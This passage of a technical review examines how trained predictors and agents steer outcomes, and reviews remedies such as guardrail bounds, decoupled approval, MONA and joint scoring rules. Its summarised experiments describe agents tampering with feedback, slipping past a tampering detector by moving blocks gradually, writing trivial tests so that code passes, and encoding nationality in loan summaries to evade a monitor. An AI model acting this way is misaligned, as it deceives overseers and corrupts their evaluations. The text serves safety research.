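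- A predictor is *dangerous* if its use behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never answering. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so a limit of 0.1 would allow a 1 per cent risk to rise to about 1.1 per cent. The posterior Pₙ supplies these probabilities.
- *R_shell* describes predictors before training. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into narrow bands with similar values of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the predictors come from random initialization.
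- *C_bad* is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share within any band.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by at most a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can compute either quantity in practice.

Within each band, the dangerous share after training is at most C_bad times the share before it, and averaging over the bands gives the result. The strength of the bound therefore depends on whether C_bad and the dangerous share before training are both small. The proof doesn't use consequence-invariance, which Bengio and colleagues offer instead as a reason to expect a small C_bad. Training that never responds to harm does not directly favour harmful predictors, so their share could increase only through an accidental link between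 danger and something that training does respond to.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require it to misjudge 100 conversational turns per user, or 10,000 in all. If the errors were independent and each had a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

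An appendix bounds the dangerous share within a single band B by

exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B Ψ_B].

The product d_B Ψ_B measures how rare harmful patterns of error are. It can be very large, because d_B is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer. The other terms offset this rarity. N_H(B) is the number of error patterns that would lead to H, K_B^μ accounts for an initialization that favours such patterns, and K_B(t) measures how strongly the features that training responds to, such as gradients, happen to distinguish dangerous predictors from others.

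The weakest point of the argument is that neural networks' errors are seldom independent. A model that misunderstands one kind of manipulative conversation may misjudge all 10,000 turns for the same reason. If that misunderstanding had a probability of 1 in 100, so would the whole disaster. Bengio and colleagues don't assume independence, and they accept that Ψ_B can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by training many predictors and finding several dangerous ones with similar losses, but finding none would not prove the claim.

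The bound is also a poor fit for some of the steering that designers of predictors worry about. It covers harms that need many coordinated errors, but the fuel forecaster can change the town with one false report. It also doesn't cover the effects of honest answers. Bengio and colleagues assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough. The recommender that gradually turned a viewer into a cookery watcher was honest throughout, so the bound would not protect her. Bengio and colleagues also assume that silence is the cautious choice, which is false for the council that repairs its bridge only when a forecast warns it.

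Much of the design is a set of requirements that nobody has yet implemented, and the paper reports no experiments. For instance, a program must rewrite the raw data before training to distinguish "a newspaper claimed that X" from "X is true". Bengio and colleagues specify what this program must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also say that consequence-invariance is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the plain rule against rewarding consequences remains to be worked out.

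### A predictor that gains influence after training

Training a predictor on a fixed record removes its incentive to steer outcomes during training. But, as Hudson and Treutlein object about oracles trained on historical records, this does not determine what the predictor will do once it has influence.

A forecaster can fit the records either by reporting its estimated probabilities truthfully or by choosing whichever report has the highest expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, the two policies give the same answers until forecasts begin to affect outcomes. After that, only the score-maximizing forecaster has a reason to prefer a calm town. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect truthful reporting. Both policies estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximizing one makes further calculations that never improve its results in training, so a learning method that favours simplicity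 might leave them out. They also think it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default. But they doubt that an oracle ignoring all of its influence would arise by default, and they know of no way to make one more likely.

Bengio and colleagues' design narrows the gap by including questions about a forecast's influence in the training target. Suppose the publishing code looks for a forecast q that equals the predictor's estimate of the probability of a shortage if q is published. A truthful predictor outputs 0.2 + 0.5q, so the code publishes 0.4. To get 0 published instead, a steering predictor would have to give a probability of 0 for a shortage if 0 is published, when the true probability is 0.2. Steering then requires a wrong answer to a specific question, and training can penalize that answer if the data bear on it.

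Historical data may not contain the evidence, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. A predictor that answers truthfully about these toy cases could still behave differently in a real town, where its influence is greater and the situation looks different. To address this possibility, they argue that dangerous predictors are rare. The objection is therefore somewhat weaker against their design, but how a trained network would behave in new conditions is an empirical question that nobody has tested on a predictor of this kind.

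### When the next dataset arrives

A predictor trained once on a fixed dataset would soon be out of date. Bengio and colleagues therefore allow new training runs on larger datasets that add later observations, including the effects of published predictions. Each run ignores the consequences of its own predictor, but its data reflect the effects of earlier predictors.

This is the repeated retraining described in the previous section, with longer gaps between rounds. Forecasts for the fuel town would still drift toward the fixed point, and the cookery watcher's habits would still become more regular. No predictor in the series would have an incentive to cause these changes, and a rule against rewarding consequences wouldn't stop them.

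The incentive can return if developers use the new data to choose between designs. Suppose two companies each forecast shortages for one of two identical towns. Company A's forecast of 0.4 leads to shortages in 40 per cent of weeks in its town, while Company B's forecast of 0.1 leads to shortages in 25 per cent of weeks in the other.

| Forecast | Error in A's town | Error in B's town | Average |
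|---|---|---|---|
| A reports 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.225 |
| B reports 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

An investor who judged each company on its own town would prefer B, whose error was 0.21 against A's 0.24, and would therefore reward B for calming its town with a false forecast. If the investor instead scored both forecasts on the towns' combined records, A would come out ahead, because its forecast would also benefit from the calm that B created. This works for the same reason as context swapping and has a similar limit, since combined records are a fair test only while the towns remain alike.

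Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing checkpoints by their error after deployment. To follow the spirit of that rule across several datasets, a developer would also have to avoid choosing architectures, training settings or whole research teams on that basis. Few companies could do this completely, because a firm that abandons products when they perform badly is itself running an outer loop that selects on performance after deployment.

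### What ignoring consequences costs

A predictor that can't learn from live feedback takes longer to correct its errors. If a new pipeline halves the fuel town's risk in February and the next training run is in December, the forecaster will overstate the risk for ten months. Users can mention the pipeline in their questions, and Bengio and colleagues allow the system to look up recent information when answering, but the model itself doesn't change until it is retrained. The rule also excludes A/B testing, a standard way to improve online services in which a company tries two versions on random groups of users and keeps the one with better results.

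Bengio and colleagues would also not build their predictor from an existing language model, because such models learn from text that lacks the distinction between claims and facts that the predictor requires. A developer would therefore have to pay to train the predictor from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that the rewritten data would contain everything needed to match an ordinary language model's predictions, but they have not demonstrated this in practice.

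A myopic learner gives up benefits that take time to appear. In the game against its own past, a learner that passes the test earns half a point less per step than one that fails. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the designer wants this sacrifice, but in many real tasks the designer doesn't. A language-learning service might do best to give a beginner a dull grammar lesson today so that she can enjoy reading novels next year. A myopic recommender offers her another easy quiz. It has no incentive to make her tastes more predictable or to help her learn. The training method MONA tries to recover some of the foresight that myopia removes by pairing a myopic learner with an overseer who judges the long-term value of each step.

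## Decoupled evaluation: judging outputs that were not acted on

A learner trained on an overseer's judgements may gain by influencing the overseer. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe a personal assistant trained on its user's reported satisfaction. The assistant may learn to make the user easier to satisfy, for instance by encouraging her to give high ratings out of habit or to develop preferences that follow simple rules. They call it tampering when a learner influences the process that produces its feedback. Their remedy is to collect feedback on actions chosen separately from the ones the learner takes.

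### One action to take, another to rate

A learner's policy is the set of probabilities with which it picks its actions. In decoupled approval, each step of training goes as follows.

1. The learner draws an action a from its policy and takes it.
2. It draws another action k, called the query, independently from the same policy. (By chance, k may be the same as a.)
3. A supervisor rates k, taking its long-term effects into account.
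4. The learner adjusts the probability of k according to the rating. The action a gets neither credit nor blame.

With policy parameters θ, step size α and recorded rating d, the update is

new θ = θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k),

where π(k) is the probability of choosing k. A supervisor could also prevent an action from distorting its own rating by rating every action before the learner takes it, but the learner would then have to wait for each rating. Decoupling lets the supervisor answer later.

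Uesato and colleagues illustrate the method with two actions, a useful one that deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering one that deserves a rating of 0. Taking the tampering action adds 10 to any rating the supervisor gives on that step.

| Action taken | Recorded rating if the query is the useful action | Recorded rating if the query is the tampering action |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |

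Ordinary approval training rates only the action taken, so the useful action receives 1, tampering receives 10, and the policy learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, all four combinations of action taken and action rated occur. If the policy tampers with probability p, the useful action's average rating is 1 + 10p and the tampering action's is 10p. Tampering raises both averages equally, so the useful action's average is always higher by 1.

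### The guarantee and its conditions

The example meets the paper's main assumption that a distortion c adds the same amount to the rating whatever the query is. Because the learner draws a and k independently, the distortion's average contribution to the update is the average of c times the average of ∇ log π(k). The second average is zero because a policy's probabilities sum to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as if nobody had tampered, even if the supervisor can't recognize tampering.

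This argument applies to one policy at a time, and the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the learner both takes and queries the tampering action more often, so inflated ratings coincide with queries about tampering. A Q-learner that averages ratings across periods can therefore assign tampering a higher value than other actions. A similar mixing of periods caused errors in Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. They prove that, with this correction, the learned difference between any two actions converges to the true difference in approval.

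Each version of Q-learning ran 100 times on the two-action example. With decoupling and the correction, the learner preferred the useful action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

Decoupling hides the incentive to tamper but does not remove it, so an outer loop could still expose it. A learner that always tampers gets an average rating of 10, compared with 1 for a learner that never tampers.

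### Ratings stored in movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional room, where the distance between two blocks stores the feedback and the agent can move the blocks. The agent must collect small apples and then unlock a door to reach a large one. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

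| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

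The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is a baseline for accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from myopic training on approval. Without decoupling, agents trained this way tampered only when the blocks lay along their route to the apples. Decoupling removed much of this tampering. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which escaped the detector in 46 per cent of episodes.

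In another task, the supervisor's ratings discouraged tampering, and every approval-trained agent tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore matters most when the supervisor can't recognize tampering. The agents trained with an automated supervisor for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate. A human supervisor would also have to imagine what each untaken action would have led to.

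### Scoring a forecast that nobody saw

A forecaster could use the same procedure by drawing two forecasts, publishing one and scoring the other against the outcome. Suppose the fuel forecaster picks at random between 0 and 0.4. The expected squared errors are:

| Published forecast | Error of a forecast of 0 | Error of a forecast of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

If the designer scores the published forecast, a forecast of 0 has an average error of 0.20, and a forecast of 0.4 has an average error of 0.24, so the forecaster does better with 0. If the designer scores the unpublished forecast instead, and the forecaster picks each option half the time, the average error is 0.30 for a forecast of 0 and 0.22 for a forecast of 0.4. Publishing 0 still calms the town, but the calm gives no special benefit to a scored forecast of 0.

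With the full range of forecasts available, the best unpublished forecast is the average shortage rate that the published ones produce, and training settles at 0.4. So a policy-gradient learner, which would otherwise drift to 0, reaches the same self-fulfilling forecast as stop-gradient training. It does not learn the shortage rate without a forecast, 0.3, because drivers still hear a published one.

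To learn that rate, the forecaster needs outcomes from people the forecast didn't reach. Each week, a designer could withhold the forecast from a random tenth of towns and score it only there. This applies the counterfactual oracle's erasure event to places instead of weeks. With 200 towns, it gives 20 scored outcomes a week while the other 180 towns still get forecasts.

Outcomes among people who received a forecast can make a useless forecaster look good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives simple examples in which forecasts exactly match the frequencies they bring about but explain none of the variation between outcomes. For example, a school might forecast a 70 per cent chance of passing for every pupil. Teachers who believe the forecast might shift their attention between the pupils they had worried about and the others until every pupil has a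 70 per cent chance. In a class whose teachers never saw the forecast, half the pupils might have a 95 per cent chance and half a 45 per cent chance. Scoring the forecast on that class would show that it doesn't distinguish pupils who are likely to pass from those who are less likely to.

### What random forecasts measure, and what they cost

If the fuel forecaster always publishes 0.4, the records show shortages in 40 per cent of weeks. That is what the reaction function 0.2 + 0.5p implies, but a town that ignored forecasts and had a constant risk of 0.4 would produce the same records. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the equivalent problem for predictions about individuals. They want to estimate

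𝔼[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome Y for people with features x if a system assigned them the prediction ŷ. When the features fully determine the prediction, each kind of person only ever receives one prediction. The data then can't separate the prediction's effect from that of the features without further assumptions.

Randomizing the predictions solves this problem. The designer can train another model to predict each person's outcome from their features and the prediction they received. That model can then estimate what a new system would cause before deployment, provided the old system sometimes gave similar people the predictions the new one would give. In simulations with Census income data and artificial feedback, including the prediction as an input made results worse when the features fully determined the prediction. When the predictions were randomized, the estimates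 carried over to a new system.

Leaving predictions out of the records adds error that can be measured. If outcomes respond linearly to predictions with slope α, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' bounds for squared error give an added loss of α² times the average squared gap between the old and new predictions. For example, a model fitted while the fuel forecaster published 0.4 would still estimate the risk at 0.4 after the forecaster switched to publishing 0. With a slope of 0.5, the real risk would be 0.2, and the added loss would be 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.04.

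Randomizing makes the public forecasts somewhat less accurate. If the fuel forecaster publishes 0.3 or 0.5 at random, the shortage rates are 0.35 and 0.45, so each forecast misses by five percentage points. Detecting the difference between those rates at two standard errors takes about 380 weeks in a single town. With forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7, it takes only about 40 weeks, but each forecast misses by 15 points and adds nine times as much squared error. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that if lenders randomized their predictions, applicants would get random interest rates, which regulation makes difficult.

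When an institution acts on a cut-off, comparing people just above it with people just below it can substitute for decoupled evaluation, because the two groups are similar but received different predictions. Conclusions about people far from the cut-off need stronger assumptions.

A designer can use the random forecasts to measure steering, but a score-maximizing forecaster could also learn from them how to steer, so the designer still needs a score that doesn't reward steering.

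### When influence spreads

Holdout scoring assumes that a forecast doesn't affect the people from whom the designer withholds it. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make a similar assumption, that a prediction affects only the person it concerns, and leave spillovers to future work. Fuel forecasts would probably break it, because drivers talk to people in neighbouring towns. Suppose a fraction s of the forecast's effect spreads to the held-out towns, so that their shortage rate is

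(1 − s) · 0.3 + s · (0.2 + 0.5p).

| Spillover s | Report with the best held-out score | Report that supervised training reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.382 |

A spillover affects a score-maximizing forecaster in the same way as a leak of the same size from a counterfactual oracle, and large spillovers make it return to the false forecast of 0. Supervised training on the held-out outcomes has an implicit stop-gradient, so it drifts toward the self-fulfilling forecast instead. A designer can reduce spillovers by withholding forecasts from whole regions, but this provides less independent evidence.

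Competition between people can also make a held-out group easier to predict. An employment service might forecast who will be hired and show employers its forecasts for most applicants, holding out the rest. If employers fill their vacancies from the applicants the service recommends, they might hire held-out applicants only 5 per cent of the time instead of half the time. An honest forecast for the held-out group then has an error of about 0.05 instead of 0.25. The service's public forecasts have improved its score on the held-out applicants, and this improvement grows as employers trust the service more.

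What a system shows evaluators may also change how they rate later outputs. Decoupled approval can still work if a user becomes more generous with all her ratings, since this favours no particular action. But a recommender can also make her fonder of the kind of thing it recommends. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if taking it raises the feedback for queries about that same action, and their guarantee doesn't cover such actions.

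Suppose a viewer would give a varied selection a rating of 1 and more cookery a rating of 0, but being shown cookery adds 10 to her rating of cookery alone. If the recommender shows cookery with probability p, the average rating under decoupled approval is 1 for the varied selection and 10p for cookery. A recommender that starts by showing cookery 5 per cent of the time therefore learns to stop showing it, while one that starts at 20 per cent learns to show only cookery. Without decoupling, the recommender learns to show only cookery from either starting point. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can still work when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, as in the 5 per cent case, but they have not proved it.

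If her new taste lasts, her ratings will favour cookery even on days when she hasn't watched any, and drawing the query independently can't undo that. Raters who don't use the service would be free of its influence, but the recommender would then learn their tastes instead of hers.

### Optimizing one step with someone else's foresight

Decoupled approval relies on a supervisor who can judge an action's later effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study what such foresight does for a myopic learner when training rates the actions it takes. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the learner maximizes

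r_I + r_A.

The immediate reward is r_I, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner gets no credit for later rewards, and the overseer must not base the estimate on the action's actual consequences. In the language-learning example, a dull grammar lesson has a low r_I, but a teacher who expects it to help the student read novels next year can give it a high r_A.

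The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner gets a high reward for behaviour its designers don't want by taking steps that work only in combination. Farquhar and colleagues use the test for control incentives described earlier to show that a MONA learner has an incentive to control the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not later states or rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning creates an incentive to control all of them.

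#### Writing one's own test

One of the three experiments closely resembles the case of a predictor that makes its own target easier. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, reads a programming problem, writes ten tests and then writes code that must pass them. An automated judge rewards the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote code that returned the list unchanged.

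The model trained with MONA received the same rewards, but its test-writing step got no credit for how easily the code later passed. It wrote more varied tests and code that really sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. An outer loop that selected models by measured reward would have picked the worse programmer. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, which makes the setting less realistic.)

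#### Loans and a blocked camera

In another experiment, the model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A model given ordinary training exceeded this by writing more negative summaries for applicants of one nationality, and a monitor looking for references to nationality rarely penalized this. A model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference to its decisions.

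The last experiment takes place on a small grid, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. In the neural-network results that Farquhar and colleagues released, ordinary training ended with this hack in 91.5 per cent of cases and with the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. MONA training ended with the hack in none and with the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. The approval used in MONA's training came from a policy that already did the task correctly, which designers seldom have.

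*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this ideal approval with a learned version, which subtracted one classifier's estimate of the chance of hacking from another's estimate of the chance of intended behaviour. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have trained long enough to learn either behaviour. The learned approver was also trained on examples of hacking, whereas MONA is supposed to work when the overseer can't detect hacking.

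### How approval becomes the target

Whether a predictor steers its targets depends largely on what its overseer tries to estimate. The recommender could reduce its total error by pushing cookery videos. If the overseer faithfully estimates future accuracy, it will approve of the push, and the myopic recommender will make it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ideal approval leads a MONA learner to a policy that is optimal for the original reward. If that reward is accuracy, the optimal policy includes any steering that increases total accuracy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a recommendation is good for the viewer, not whether it will make her easier to predict.

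Basing approval on real or simulated outcomes also restores the incentive to influence later decisions. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision and used the decision's score as the approval for the summary. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its own later decisions, but it soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to take nationality into account.

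A better-informed overseer can have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine using a prediction market to supply the approval. Traders might notice the hidden nationality in a summary, correctly expect a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then reward the hack without knowing it existed.

Even when approval depends only on the overseer's judgement, the learner has an incentive to influence that judgement within the current step. For example, it may write what the overseer likes to hear, and it has more opportunity to do so if it can explain its proposal. Decoupling the action from the query would not prevent this, because the overseer has to read the query to rate it, and persuasive wording in a query raises only that query's rating. Keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately limits how much the learner can gain this way, but the overseer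 then has to do more of the planning.

That reliance lowers performance when a learner could find good plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, where they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

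## Scoring two predictors against each other

The council with the unsafe bridge could ask for two forecasts, the chance of failure if it repairs the bridge and the chance if it doesn't. An honest predictor would answer 2 per cent and 30 per cent, and both answers would stay correct after the council read them. A forecast affects the bridge only through the council's response, so a forecast conditional on a particular response can't change the outcome it predicts.

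The council would still use the forecasts to choose an action, which gives the predictor another way to influence the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. If the unit asks for a single forecast, the predictor gets the lowest expected squared error by reporting 70 per cent. The unit then withholds the extra care, 90 per cent of these patients die, and the expected error is 0.13. With any higher forecast, the extra care would save most patients, but the expected error would be at least 0.41.

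If the unit asks for conditional forecasts, it can compare the death rate of 90 per cent without extra care to the 20 per cent with it, and give the care. But the designer can score only the forecast for the action the unit takes, because the other action has no outcome. An honest predictor has an expected error of 0.16, since death is less predictable among patients who receive the care. If the predictor instead forecasts that 95 per cent of patients die even with extra care, the unit withholds it and the expected error falls to 0.09. The unit doesn't discover that the forecast is false, because no patient receives the care.

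### The impossibility result for one predictor

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule solves this problem for a single predictor when the decision-maker always takes the action with the most attractive forecast. A symmetric rule, such as squared error or the logarithmic score, treats all outcomes alike. Under any such rule, the predictor can sometimes score better by misleading the decision-maker about which action is best. In their example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic score, an honest predictor has an expected score of −0.69. If it claims that the better action succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the decision-maker chooses the worse one and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56.

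An asymmetric rule could reward the predictor more when patients live. The designer would have to put a value on every possible outcome, which Hudson wants to avoid because people find it very hard to specify everything they care about. Rewarding a predictor according to the decision-maker's later satisfaction has a similar drawback, since the outcome may change what the decision-maker wants or can report.

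Another solution is to choose actions partly at random. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues divide the score for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. If the unit withholds care from one patient in a hundred, the score for those cases is multiplied by a hundred. On average, the forecasts for both actions then get full weight, and the predictor can't gain by making either action more likely. Uesato and colleagues' correction for decoupled approval also divides by a probability.

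Chen and colleagues prove that strict incentives for honesty require every action to have some probability of being chosen, however bad its forecast. For every 10,000 patients of this type, the unit would refuse care to 100, about 70 of whom would die as a result. The less often the unit refuses care, the more the designer must multiply the rare scores, so the largest possible payment grows without limit. People may also be unable to commit to carrying out a terrible action whenever a random number generator selects it. If the predictor expects them to back out, it can safely lie about that action.

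### Subtracting the rival's score

Hudson gets around the impossibility result by using at least two predictors and paying each for doing better than the others. If pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for the chosen action and o is the outcome, its score is

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, o) − the average of s(pⱼ, o) over its rivals j,

where s is a symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule. With two predictors, squared error and a yes-or-no outcome of true probability q, the first predictor's expected score is

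(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

The uncertainty term q(1 − q), which a lone predictor can reduce by steering the outcome, appears in both predictors' errors and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Making the outcome more or less predictable therefore affects both predictors equally. In the intensive care unit example, two honest predictors each expect a score of zero whether or not the patient gets the care.

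When the forecasts conflict, the unit in Hudson's main version believes the more favourable one for each action, then takes the action that looks best. This rule protects the unit when both predictors tell the same lie. Suppose both claim that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care, so the unit withholds it. If one predictor switches to the true figure of 20 per cent, the unit believes that figure and gives the care. The honest predictor then gains 0.75², or about 0.56, and its rival loses the same amount.

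#### The theorem and its assumptions

Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would have chosen if they had known the true probabilities, and every predictor forecasts that action honestly. An equilibrium is a set of reports in which no predictor could do better by changing only its own report. Honesty about every action is always an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action, and it doesn't cover how training would reach an equilibrium.

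With two predictors, either can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other. Since their scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. The proof then only has to show that any harmful lie would let one of them expect more than zero.

- If a forecast makes a bad action look better than the best one, the decision-maker takes the bad action. The other predictor can tell the truth about it without changing the decision, and so beats the liar.
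- If every predictor makes the best action look worse than it is, any one of them can report the truth, get that action chosen and beat the rest.

Under the theorem, predictors have no reason to lie about actions the decision-maker rejects, but they aren't always penalized for doing so. The threat of a rival's response rules out some extreme lies. For example, a predictor might say that death is certain without extra care. Under the logarithmic score, a rival could then claim a risk of only 19 per cent, get the care withheld, and win an unlimited amount whenever a patient survived. A forecast of certain death therefore can't be part of an equilibrium under that score. It can be under squared error, because the rival would lose more than it gained by falsely claiming 19 per cent.

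A decision-maker could enforce honesty about every action by always choosing one on which the forecasts disagree, if there is one. But any small error would then produce a disagreement, so the choice of action would have nothing to do with its merits. Hudson suggests a more practical approach, which is to randomize among actions the decision-maker is willing to take. Under mild conditions, predictors then have to be honest about all of those actions, and the decision-maker never has to risk a catastrophic one. The intensive care unit could compare two promising treatments this way without refusing treatment.

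Believing only the more favourable forecast discards half the information, which a decision-maker may be reluctant to do. With two predictors, averaging the forecasts also works, provided the decision-maker's preferences fit expected-utility theory or satisfy a slightly weaker condition. With more predictors, averaging can fail. If twenty predictors all say that extra care means certain death, no single one can lower the average enough for the decision-maker to choose the care. The paper's preprint, Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), proves that averaging works again if groups of predictors can change their reports together, because nineteen of them could correct the average and gain at the expense of the one that didn't change.

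Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem. Any symmetric joint score that guarantees these results for every possible set of decision-maker preferences must take the form above plus, at most, a term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts. Hudson concludes that training is unlikely to produce these incentives by accident, so a designer who wants them has to build the competition in.

### Competing over the fuel forecast

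Conditional forecasts suit a decision-maker who picks from a list of actions. The fuel town has thousands of drivers, and nobody can ask for a forecast for every combination of things they might do. The designer can still have two predictors compete over a single public forecast. One of them publishes a report a, and the other sees it and gives a private forecast, which the designer keeps secret until the week is over. The rival's best answer is the true probability after publication, f(a). The publisher's expected score is therefore

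−(f(a) − a)²,

which is highest at the fixed point, 0.4. A report of 0 still calms the town and lowers the publisher's error to 0.20, but it lowers the rival's error to 0.16, so the publisher scores −0.04.

The rival has to see the published forecast before answering. Suppose people follow forecasts more closely, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, and the rival commits in advance to the fixed point of 0.5. A publisher that reports 1 raises the true probability to 0.9. Its forecast is then off by 0.1 and the rival's by 0.4, so the publisher gains 0.15 in squared error because the rival could not adjust to its report.

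When there are several fixed points, the publisher scores zero at each of them, so in the bank-run example all three self-fulfilling forecasts earn the same score. Competition removes the reward for choosing the more predictable future, but it doesn't add one for choosing the future in which the bank survives. Which forecast the publisher settles on may depend on how training started, as it does with a stop-gradient.

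### Training against a copy

Hudson tested joint scoring in a small simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes for each action. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose more attractive actions more often and, when forecasts conflicted, believed the more favourable one. The predictors were trained on the logarithmic score, and the gradient included their effect on the decision, so ordinary training directly rewarded them for steering it.

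Hudson compared ordinary training with two versions of the joint score. In the *exact* version, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same model. Training then adjusted each forecast in turn while holding the other fixed.

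Ordinary training gave the highest accuracy on the actions that the decision-maker chose, because the model had steered the choice towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from that point the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With both versions of the joint score, all of these measures kept improving and the decision-maker ended up better off. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant. Hudson explains that steering builds on itself because a badly wrong forecast for an action gives the model a stronger incentive to steer the decision-maker away from that action, which makes the forecast less likely to be corrected.

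#### Unlearning a habit of steering

In another experiment, Hudson started with a model that had already learned to steer and tried three ways of training it to stop. Two used the versions of the joint score. The third removed the gradient through the decision, so the model no longer had an incentive to influence it.

The version with two different forecasts reduced steering faster and further than removing the incentive did. It also ended with higher accuracy and better results for the decision-maker. The exact version did about as well as removing the incentive, because the two methods have almost the same gradient. When the copies agree, their scores cancel for every action, so changing the action does not change the net score, and only the reward for honest forecasting remains. The same thing happens in the fuel town, where a forecaster that competes against a frozen copy of its own current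 report has an expected-score slope of 2(f(p) − p), the stop-gradient update for squared error.

The benefit over removing the incentive alone therefore seems to come from the disagreement between the forecasts. Hudson suggests that when one forecast for an action is better than the other, the better one gains if the decision-maker chooses that action, because the outcome exposes the other's error. The preprint has a different guess, that training tried a wider range of actions. No experiment tests either explanation separately, and the difference between the two versions of the joint score was not statistically significant. The simulation's actions and outcomes are also artificial. Hudson found no major changes after switching to squared error, averaging the forecasts, adding more competitors, training on historical data first, or limiting the choice to actions of above-average appeal.

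For a learner trained by gradients alone, competing against an exact copy therefore adds little beyond what a stop-gradient provides. Competition helps more with methods that restore the missing steering term, such as policy gradients. In the fuel town, a learner trained this way moves to 0.4 instead of 0 when scored against a rival that answers f(a). An outer loop that keeps the publishers with the best joint scores wouldn't favour steering either. In this sense the design removes the incentive to steer instead of hiding it, as long as the rival is well informed and nobody selects on ordinary accuracy. If a company ran several competing pairs and kept the one with the lowest total error, the incentive would return.

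### When one predictor knows more

If the predictors have different knowledge, their scores no longer cancel for every action. A better-informed predictor gains most where its rival is most wrong, so it has an incentive to steer towards those cases.

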